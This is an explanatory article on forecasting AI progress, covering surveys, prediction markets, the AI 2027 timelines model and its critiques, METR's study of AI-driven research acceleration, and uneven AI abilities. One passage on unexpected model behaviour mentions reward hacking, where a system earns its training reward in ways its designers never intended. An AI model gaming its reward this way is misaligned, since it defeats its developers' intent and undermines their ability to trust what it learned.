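# Forecasts of AI progress: what they leave out, and whether progress can be predicted

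## What forecasts of AI progress try to predict

AI forecasting is the attempt to predict what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, when, and with what consequences. A forecast in the strict sense is a statement precise enough to check later, usually with a date and a probability, such as "a 50% chance by 2040". Officials, investors and AI companies plan around such statements. Critics ask whether forecasts mainly reduce a complicated process to a curve or a date and leave out what matters most. They also ask whether anyone can predict AI progress at all.

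Forecasts have to simplify, which becomes a problem when they leave out something that would have changed the answer. How predictable progress is depends heavily on what is being predicted. Forecasters have had some success predicting measured quantities a year or two ahead when those quantities have followed a steady trend. Nobody has shown a reliable way to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Much of the preparation for AGI can go ahead without a date.

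AI systems are already very capable. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), as of November 2026 AI was writing more than 90% of the code added to the AI company Anthropic's codebase, and its rival OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent labour for every workday of human labour. An academic AI researcher reports in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that it is now very hard to find concrete tasks that colleagues would confidently say AI will not be able to do for a long time.

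### Scores, capabilities, use and effects

The narrowest forecasts predict scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a closely watched measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert on the institute's standing panel gave a 50% chance that by 2030 some model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, which anyone can check when the time comes.

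A capability is the ability to do a kind of work, whether or not that work appears on a test. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked researchers when 39 tasks would become feasible for AI, from folding laundry to building a payment-processing website from scratch. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could make a system do the task within a year if it chose to. A task can therefore count as feasible before anyone has built or sold a system that does it. Forecasts of AGI also predict a capability, but one that covers most or all cognitive work.

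An AI capability exists before it is widely used in the economy, and its effects on society come later still. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the policy research organisation RAND, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it starts to measurably change things like productivity and jobs. By this account, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. AI may well take less time, since software spreads over existing networks (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch) and a capable enough AI could help with its own roll-out.

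Some forecasts estimate the delay between AI being able to do jobs and actually doing them. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and the "diffusion gap" as the time from AGI until AI actually does half of those jobs. The post gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. The length of the gap depends on regulation, training and office habits as much as on AI.

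Some forecasts predict AI's effects on society without predicting its capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how AI would rank by 2040 on a scale that compares technologies by their impact on society. Experts gave a 35% probability to the level of electricity, 24% to the level of agriculture and 11% to the level of the rise of humans. These forecasts don't give a date for AGI. Benchmark forecasts don't predict social effects either, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that broader effects may or may not follow from large benchmark gains.

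### AGI, HLMI and full automation of labour

There is no agreed definition of AGI, so each forecast needs its own. The Forecasting Research Institute's unusually exact definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from its users, has a four-part definition. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises it as too strict in one respect and too lenient in another. The definition requires general robotic abilities, which an AI could lack while doing any remote job, but leaves out long stretches of independent work, which most remote jobs need.

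The wording matters so much that people disagree about whether AGI already exists. In October 2026, Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers, defining AGI as AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of this small sample answered that AGI already exists. A researcher who gave that answer and someone who predicts AGI in 2050 might agree on every fact about present systems.

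Surveys of AI researchers mostly avoid the word and use two other terms. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), as Grace and colleagues define it, arrives when machines working without human help could do every task better than people and at lower cost. Full automation of labour arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. Respondents are to set aside anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. (The HLMI label has also carried a lower bar. Sarma and colleagues cite a version that needs only most professions, done as well as a typical human does them.)

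In the newest round of the survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2042 and full automation of labour a 50% chance by 2098. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives these dates, which come from answers collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Asking about "all occupations" instead of "all tasks" moved the answer by 56 years, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job.

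The reason for the large gap is unclear. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would make the later date reasonable, but the 2023 questionnaire doesn't support this explanation because its instructions for both questions were to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Grace and colleagues, who found a gap of more than sixty years in each earlier round, say they do not know the cause, but they list differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question on full automation, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. It seems plausible that thinking of such a job leads respondents to give a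 later date. 80,000 Hours, which publishes careers research, suggests that respondents may imagine people staying on in a few roles, such as the priesthood, or may just not be thinking carefully. Whatever the cause, a half-century gap between two milestones that mean nearly the same thing is a reason to distrust the precision of either date.

### Five ways of forecasting

Expert surveys rely on the judgement of people who build or study AI. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues, and combined them into a curve that gives a probability for each year. Relying on this curve means assuming that knowing how AI works helps in predicting when advances will come, and the survey team warns that its respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. The answers also depend on how the question is worded. Respondents'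 answers implied a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 17 years when they were asked to name the year, but within 34 years when they were asked for the probability by fixed years. About 10% of those invited to the newest round replied, and researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented. Those companies' chief executives have the best view of the next systems, as 80,000 Hours notes, but they also have money to raise.

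Forecaster panels and prediction markets rely on people chosen or rewarded for accuracy. Some panels recruit superforecasters, who have proven records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-run questions. Each participant gives a probability or places a bet, and the organisers combine these into a running estimate that can shift within days of a new model's release. As of February 2026, Metaculus users averaged a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. The main weakness of these methods is that they assume skill at forecasting next year's elections carries over to an unprecedented event decades away. Markets also have the problem that long bets tie up bettors' money. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on standard questions. This makes good short-run forecasts easy to get, but it is unclear how far that success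 extends to other kinds of question.

Extending a trend needs less judgement. The analyst measures something repeatedly, fits a line or curve, and reads off a future value. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI output on text-based work tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. The paper projects that leading models will complete most text-based tasks with 88% to 97% success by 2030 if recent trends persist, which is its main assumption. The projection covers only text tasks done to a minimally sufficient standard, which falls short of doing a job well.

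Causal models are attempts to explain what drives the trend. The best known is the Biological Anchors model, which Ajeya Cotra built in 2020 for the funder Open Philanthropy. It starts from estimates of the human brain's computing power, projects how much computing power developers will be able to afford, and estimates when the two will meet. Its original median was around 2050. A later model by Tom Davidson adds a feedback loop in which AI does part of the research that improves AI, so progress can exceed its past rate. Both models produce a probability for each year, and Davidson's also estimates how quickly AI would go from human level to far beyond it. Sarma and colleagues object that estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, that modest changes in such inputs can shift the date by decades, and that the step from brain-sized computing power to general intelligence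 is itself an assumption. Still, critics can see which numbers to dispute, which is an advantage over a bare trend line.

A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, not necessarily the most probable one. A prominent example is *AI 2027*, published in 2025. Scenario writers combine trends, model results and their own guesses about how companies and governments behave into a sequence of events, each following from the last. They have to assume that the path is plausible enough to learn from. Adding detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true in full. If ten independent steps each have a 90% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is about 35%. Sarma and colleagues defend the method by comparing it to defence planning, where officials prepare for a contingency without first agreeing on how likely it is.

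The methods overlap in the evidence they use. The dates in *My AI Opinions*, for instance, rely on METR's time-horizon trend, and anyone who answers a survey may have seen the same graph. Sarma and colleagues treat the shift towards earlier dates across surveys, markets and computing models as a stronger signal because the methods are independent. It's probably somewhat stronger, but forecasts that react to the same evidence can't be counted as separate evidence.

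### Reading a median and a range

The figure in headlines is usually the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. People often repeat it as "the date AGI will arrive", which ignores the 50% chance that AGI arrives later. *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. That puts only a 50% chance on AGI arriving between 2027 and 2045 and leaves a 25% chance that it arrives after 2045, so an arrival in 2050 would not show that the forecast was foolish.

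That range extends seven years before the median and eleven years after it. Forecasts of when something will first happen are often lopsided in this way, because the event can't come earlier than today but can come arbitrarily late, or never. Any chance of "never" also makes an average date meaningless, but the median is still defined as long as that chance is below one half.

Some forecasts of when AGI will arrive assume that it arrives by a certain date. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when most of their panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens before 2100, the experts gave a median of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. They put the chance of it happening before 2100 at 80%. Multiplying the probabilities gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065. This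 calculation is approximate because it combines typical answers to two separate questions, but it shows that the experts expect AGI later than the 2050 figure suggests.

A survey's curve also mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The result is wide partly because each researcher is unsure and partly because researchers disagree with one another, and a reader can't separate the two from the average alone. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. Charts often draw a shaded band around such a curve, and this band was narrower in the 2023 results than in 2022. Grace and colleagues warn that it narrowed because a larger sample let them estimate the average researcher's view more precisely,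 not because the researchers' predictions had converged.

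## What forecasting models leave out: the case of AI 2027

Critics who say forecasts oversimplify AI progress argue that forecasts leave out features of how people build AI, and that some of those features affect when AI reaches a given level. They conclude that a forecast that omits them misleads anyone who relies on it.

The first premise is undisputed but proves little, because every model leaves something out. A tide table ignores the wind and is still useful to most sailors on most days. The argument depends on the second premise. To establish it, a critic has to show that including the missing feature would change a particular forecast by more than the uncertainty the forecaster had already admitted. The direction of the change also matters, because two omissions can cancel each other. Someone who knows only that a factor is missing can't yet tell whether the forecast is too early or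 too late.

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, is an unusually good case for studying what forecasting models leave out. Its code and numbers are public, critics have examined both, and enough has happened since then to compare the forecast with events.

### How the timelines model works

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote AI 2027 as a month-by-month story. In it, a leading AI company automates coding in early 2027 and has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by the end of that year. Five research appendices support the story. One of them, *Timelines Forecast*, estimates when the leading company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, only much faster and more cheaply. The story uses an early date from a wide range,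 and no author's median was 2027.

The fullest explanation of the model comes from a hostile critic, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025) works through the roughly 300 lines of code and redraws the curves. Eli Lifland, one of the model's two main forecasters, checked the piece for factual errors.

The simpler of the model's two methods starts from METR's time horizon, which the forecasters put at 15 minutes in early 2025 for an 80% success rate. They then estimated how long the horizon would have to be for an AI to count as a superhuman coder. Lifland chose ten years, a high threshold meant to allow for the limitations of METR's tests. The other main forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, chose a month and a half.

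For the growth curve, the forecasters gave about 40% of the weight to an "exponential" curve, on which the horizon doubles every 4.5 months, and about 40% to a "superexponential" one, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Ten doublings turn a horizon of 15 minutes into 256 hours, or roughly a month and a half of full-time work, which is Jurkovic's threshold. This takes 45 months on the exponential curve and 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹), or about 29, months on the superexponential one.

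The model then adds a few months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough, and shortens the total time because AI helps with AI research. The simulation starts with algorithmic research running at about 1.1 times its 2024 speed. This multiplier rises day by day as progress accumulates, up to the value the forecasters chose for the arrival of the superhuman coder. Only algorithmic research speeds up this way, so the code averages its multiplier with a fixed value of 1 for computing power. Because the speed-up applies to every curve, even the "exponential" one grows faster than exponentially in calendar time. The program repeats the simulation many times with randomly drawn parameters and reports the spread of dates.

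The forecasters preferred their second method, called benchmarks-and-gaps. It starts from the date when AI matches the best human on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning engineering tasks. It then estimates how long the time horizon will take to reach a lower threshold, software projects of about a month with clear instructions and automatic tests of whether the code works. Real research engineering is messier, so the model adds time for a series of gaps, such as the step up to larger and more complex software. The forecasters' point estimates were about 18 months for the time-horizon stage and about 24 for the gaps.

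The model addresses the simplification critique through its gaps, which put numbers on what benchmarks leave out, but each number is a guess about a technology that did not yet exist. A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* objected that people are bad at judging which skills a task needs, so they keep finding new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. The reply there was that earlier benchmarks had been more obviously far from superhuman coding, though people had once thought chess required general intelligence.

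### What titotal found in the code

On the superexponential curve, the first doubling of the horizon takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median was 2035.

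A curve that eventually breaks down can still be a good approximation over a short period, as titotal accepts. But the forecasters still needed evidence for the 10% figure, which affects the result more than almost any other parameter and which the original code treated as certain. One of their arguments was that companies now release models sooner after training them. This actually implies slower progress, because if older models waited longer before release, they were finished earlier than their release dates suggest. Lifland agreed to remove the argument. Another was that going from one-month to two-month projects takes less extra skill than going from one day to two. titotal doubted this for AI, since there are far more tutorials and worked examples of short tasks to train on. The forecasters also pointed out that the horizon had recently been doubling every 3.5 months, against seven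 months over the whole period since 2019. That is evidence of a speed-up, but it fits a one-off jump or a new, steady faster rate as well as it fits continuing acceleration.

The model also fits the past poorly. titotal ran the research speed-up backwards from 2025 and found that it implied AI progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. In the appendix, Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. With the speed-up included, the median superexponential curve missed METR's historical measurements altogether. titotal then fitted two other curves, each with three parameters, to the same 11 data points. Both fitted closely, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

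Some of the problems were differences between the text and the code. The appendix described fitting a curve to RE-Bench scores to find when AI would match the best human, and that fit gave an 80% range from early 2026 to early 2027. The code instead used ranges that each forecaster had entered by hand, from September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and from August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. Lifland said that the fit had "informed" these numbers and promised to correct the write-up. titotal, who had called the omission a falsehood, also made a correction after finding the hand-entered range in a table. A graph that the authors had circulated as a picture of their forecast did not come from the model. In its caption, each doubling took 15% less time than the one before, whereas the model used 10%, and Lifland agreed that the graph was not representative.

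Only a small part of titotal's critique concerns omissions. titotal lists factors that the model ignores, including the supply of data, regulation, total investment and where talented people work, but doesn't ask for them to be added. titotal argues that 11 data points can't support even the nine or more parameters the model already had, and that each added parameter gives the forecaster another place to guess. titotal therefore wanted fewer factors in the model, whereas people who complain that forecasts are too simple want more. Both complaints can be fair, because a missing factor may matter a great deal even if there is no data from which to estimate its size.

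### The defence, and the objection from bottlenecks

Lifland accepted several specific points but disagreed about method. An updated model, posted on the website in June 2025, allowed the 10% figure to vary and moved the median date in Lifland's preferred version to 2030. The first version had given a median of December 2028, but Lifland's personal forecast was already 2030, to allow for undiscovered mistakes.

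The broader defence of such models is that people have to act on some view of the future. Someone who rejects AI 2027 and carries on as before is also relying on a forecast, but one without numbers anyone could check. AI forecasting is unlikely to reach the standards of physics in time to be useful, so a flawed model that states its assumptions may be the best available. titotal responds that people should look for plans that work despite extreme uncertainty about how AI will develop.

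Defenders are right that a forecast people can check is more useful than a hunch that can't be checked. But that doesn't excuse the mismatch between the text and the code, which made the model look better supported by data than it was. Many readers also took away only the date, which was the least reliable part of the forecast.

Another objection is that AI may speed up AI research less than the scenario's fast pace requires. Steve Newman's *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) applies a rule from computer engineering that the parts of a process that are not sped up limit how much faster the whole process can go. If AI made 90% of research work instantaneous and the other 10% took as long as ever, research would go only ten times faster. Newman argued that AI research consists of many different activities and that some bottlenecks would be hard to work around.

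An AI 2027 author replied to Newman that the analysis already accounted for bottlenecks, but granted that forecasting by listing the steps ahead resembles planning, and that planners usually underestimate how long things take. In *Updates from Comments on “AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law”*, Newman conceded having misread one of the milestones, the "superhuman AI researcher". AI 2027 defines this as the point where a company would sooner give up all its human researchers than its AI ones, so no part of the work would have to wait for a human, though experiments would still need computing power and time. Newman still found the very high speed-ups hard to believe, but allowed that this could be a failure of intuition.

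### Grading the forecast

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what had happened and found that overall progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. Treating every prediction separately, instead of grouping them by category, gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that newer data put the pace at about 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%.

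The average combines very different results. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue came to about $20 billion, a little above the predicted $18 billion. The company reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. METR's time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the April 2025 model at the scenario's speed, but 0.66 times as fast as the curve in the faulty graph. On this measure, people who judged AI 2027 by the graph saw progress fall short of the forecast, although it closely matched the model's run.

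The 1.04 doesn't confirm the superexponential curve, because the two curves still predicted nearly the same growth. Before any research speed-up, the horizon grows over nine months by a factor of 4.0 on the exponential curve and about 4.3 on the superexponential one. No existing measurement of time horizons is precise enough to distinguish the two.

The blog Second Thoughts made a sharper criticism. It noted that, on the forecasters' own estimate, AI had given AI research only 17% of the speed-up they had predicted, and it argued that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. An AI 2027 author answered that the leading companies' revenue, a measure of real-world usefulness, had since overtaken the prediction. That is a fair answer about usefulness in general, but it doesn't address the shortfall in the research speed-up, which mattered more because everything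 the scenario describes for 2027 depends on it.

The speed-up fell short mainly because of its starting point. The authors had assumed that AI was already helping researchers in early 2025, and they later lowered their estimate of how much it helped. METR had run a trial in which experienced developers took 19% longer when they used the AI tools of early 2025. METR (2026) reports that when it tried to repeat the measurement, more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Their refusal biased the new measurement of the speed-up downwards, and METR thought the tools of early 2026 probably helped more than the earlier ones.

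The authors responded by replacing the model in December 2025. The new one, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the original had, in large part because it assumed smaller research speed-ups along the way. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported this as a delay to a "doom timeline", and Kokotajlo now gave a date of "around 2030".

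*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved the forecast earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder, a slightly weaker milestone than the superhuman coder, went from late 2029 to mid-2028. This was partly because of new data on time horizons, and partly because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the required horizon from three years to one. The required horizon is an input to a formula, but its value is a judgement, and one good model release was enough to change it by a factor of three.

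By August the AI Futures Project had conceded that nobody knew which time horizon corresponds to automated coding, or whether any finite one does. It added two other ways of estimating the date, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar answers, which Kokotajlo found somewhat reassuring. But the same few people chose the parameters for each, and they acknowledged that they might have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

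### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

The evidence up to this point suggested that the forecast was roughly right in outline but somewhat too fast. On 5 November 2026, METR released contrary evidence in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff.

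The blogger Zvi quotes METR's main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It based this judgment partly on an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It attributed most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

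Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's reading of data they can't see, and METR says much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further caveats from the study. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

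The 80% figure is less certain than the doubling. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR accepts that causes other than AI-assisted research probably played a large role in late 2025. The parts that Anthropic removed include METR's argument that AI accounts for most of the acceleration by October 2026.

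Five days after METR's study, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* as a 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress due to AI. (Crediting AI with 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale gives 2 to the power 0.8, or about 1.74.) By that estimate, the speed-up was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, they had published probability distributions for the same quantity. The most aggressive, Kokotajlo's, gave a less than 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November.

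A 1.7-fold speed-up means the researchers must be working much faster. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster in three steps. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

Capabilities depend on better algorithms as well as on computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double, and three times as fast if the two had contributed equally before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, partly because it is unclear how much AI contributed to the acceleration.

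Better algorithms require experiments as well as researchers' labour. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of computing power for experiments. If that computing power stays the same, making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes even more labour, which Cotra puts at about ten times the original amount.

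The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal shares, and Cotra calls it very uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated about twelvefold, but METR treated their answers as very weak evidence. Still, even half of Cotra's estimate would be far above what forecasters believed a few months earlier. In May, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reported an estimate of about 1.6-fold from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and a similar one from the AI Futures team.

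The calculation also bears on Newman's objection. If Cotra is roughly right, researchers who work ten times as fast make progress only twice as fast, because experiments take time and the problems get harder. This would support both Newman's claim that bottlenecks are large and AI 2027's claim that they have not stopped progress from accelerating. METR looked for bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next year and found no good evidence of any, but its view had changed several times during the study and it was not confident in the result.

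### Which omissions made the forecast too fast, and which too slow

AI 2027 predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred, mainly because its authors overestimated how much AI was already helping with research. Factors missing from the model may also have contributed to the error. The model does not treat data separately and assumes that it improves in step with algorithms. Lifland guesses that modelling data properly would make the predicted dates slightly later.

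On the other side, the authors had no measure of research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. In August Brendan Halstead noted that they were not tracking it, even though preliminary results put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts on one set of tasks. Their simplest November forecast extends the trend in research taste and predicts a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. They also knew little about models that companies had not released. As Zvi points out, the acceleration is easy to miss in public models alone, and METR's estimate was higher than Anthropic's published 1.7 because it included newer internal models. Their forecasting model also did not account for AI speeding up chip design and production, which matters mostly after coding is automated.

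The model's largest errors in both directions were in the research speed-up, which it had included from the start. The April 2025 version set the speed-up too high for 2025. The December 2025 version used smaller speed-ups in response, and by November 2026 its successor's estimate was too low. Lifland and colleagues have looked for the cause but say they reached no strong conclusions. The problem was that nobody could measure the speed-up well, and the evidence that would have helped most was inside the companies.

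The second premise of the simplification critique holds for AI 2027, since things the model missed or misjudged did move the dates by years. But it doesn't follow that such forecasts predict progress that is too fast, as critics usually conclude. Checking the model against the past would not have been enough, because past data contain very little information about how strong a feedback loop will become when it is only just starting. titotal calculated that the speed-up equation could match the record since 2022 only if the final multiplier, for a superhuman coder, were 1.17. titotal took this as a sign that the equation was wrong, which seems right, given that METR's central estimate for October 2026 is already well above that figure.

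Events with a probability below 4% sometimes happen, and this one may not have happened. If the true acceleration is 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, and AI accounts for 80% of it, then the speed-up due to AI is only about 1.2, which is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for the year. But if METR's central estimate is correct, the authors' stated uncertainty was much too narrow for the quantity that most affects their later dates. titotal had warned in 2025 that even the wide bands on the model's graphs severely understated the uncertainty.

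The same warning applies to the newest forecast, the November update. All its forecasters, who also called for a pause in frontier development, now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 at 35% to 65%. The biggest reason they give for the change is METR's study, but they have not been able to see most of its key evidence.

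## Abilities unlike human ones, and what they do to forecasts

AI 2027 made its largest errors about the research speed-up, which it had included in its model but misjudged. Some critics say forecasters leave out something more basic. In their view, forecasters describe AI as if it were a person getting steadily cleverer, when its complexity is non-human. The idea of non-human complexity is vague, but it can mean three fairly exact things.

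"Abilities unlike human ones" can mean abilities that don't follow the human order of difficulty. A person who can do tasks that people find very hard can nearly always do easy ones, so a mathematics professor can count the mugs on a table. If an AI system does the professor's work but miscounts the mugs, its abilities are uneven. Researchers can measure this unevenness by giving the same tasks to people and machines.

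"Non-human complexity" can also mean behaviour that emerges from training without anyone having specified it. The author of a payroll program writes down what it should do and then checks that it does it, whereas developers of a language model choose data, an objective and a training procedure, and find out afterwards what the model does. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out that general-purpose models have no specification to check them against. Its examples of unexpected behaviour include new abilities and "reward hacking", where a system earns its training reward in a way its designers never intended.

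The phrase can also refer to the development process, in which many parts interact. A system's performance depends on pretraining (learning from a huge body of text), reinforcement learning (further training that rewards successful attempts), how long the model reasons before it answers, and the software that lets it work as an agent. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, counts these as the four drivers of progress. Companies can work on any of them, and improving one can change how much the others help.

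Unusual abilities don't necessarily make AI unpredictable. Forecasters can cope with them if the abilities follow a pattern and forecasters look for it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six hypothetical self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5%. One does worse as roads get more winding. Another does worse as fog thickens, which a passenger can plan around. The failures of two others have no simple pattern.

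### Picturing AI on a human ladder

Critics argue that people judge how hard a task is for AI by how hard they would find it themselves. People then assume that AI can already do everything easier than the hardest task they have seen it do, and that it will master harder tasks in order of difficulty. If AI's abilities are uneven, both assumptions can fail, leading forecasters to expect some simple abilities too early and some very hard ones too late.

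There is some evidence that people think this way. For *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017), researchers asked 88 people to predict when "Vicki", an AI that answered questions about images, would be right. They often expected it to get counting questions right, although such systems were then bad at counting. For the hardest tasks, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have accepted some signs as a reason to panic. One sign was AI solving the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

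The observation that the tasks that are hard for machines differ from those that are hard for people is much older. In what is now called Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers play checkers or take intelligence tests at an adult level, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He explained that the sensory and motor parts of the brain evolved over a billion years, so people see and move superbly without noticing the difficulty, and that deliberate reasoning is a thin layer on top of these older abilities.

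*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists neglect of this paradox among four fallacies behind overconfident predictions. Another is treating success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence, which the engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. A third is describing programs with words like "understand" and naming tests after the skills they are meant to measure, so that a high score on a "reading comprehension" dataset is reported as machines reading better than people. The last is assuming that intelligence doesn't need a body.

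Mitchell used all four to explain why forecasts had come too early, opening with the self-driving cars promised for 2020. But Moravec's paradox also implies that some of the tasks hardest for humans will be easy for machines, which would lead forecasters to predict success at them too late. Mitchell listed complex mathematical problems among the tasks that had proved relatively easy for machines. The same passage listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the next year. The paradox describes a tendency with large exceptions, so a forecaster can't simply reverse the human ranking of difficulty.

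### Easy questions that models still get wrong

Mitchell returned to the subject in *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay for The Yale Review named after a common term for uneven abilities. Among people, skill at one kind of problem usually predicts skill at similar ones, so employers can learn something about a candidate from an exam. Exams also rest on unstated assumptions, such as that the candidate has not memorised a large part of the internet. Mitchell argues that when those assumptions don't hold, a machine's passing score may predict little about how it will do at work.

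*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested 21 models on several wordings of the same questions. Some of the questions came from GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems on which the median model scored about 94%. The median model failed at least one other wording of 18% of the questions it had originally got right, and passed at least one other wording of 64% of those it had originally got wrong. A score can therefore hide abilities as well as weaknesses. The study also found that the original wording didn't systematically help or hurt the models.

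*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google researchers published in November, is the most direct test of the tasks people find easiest. It has 544 text and image questions, grouped into sets of four close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

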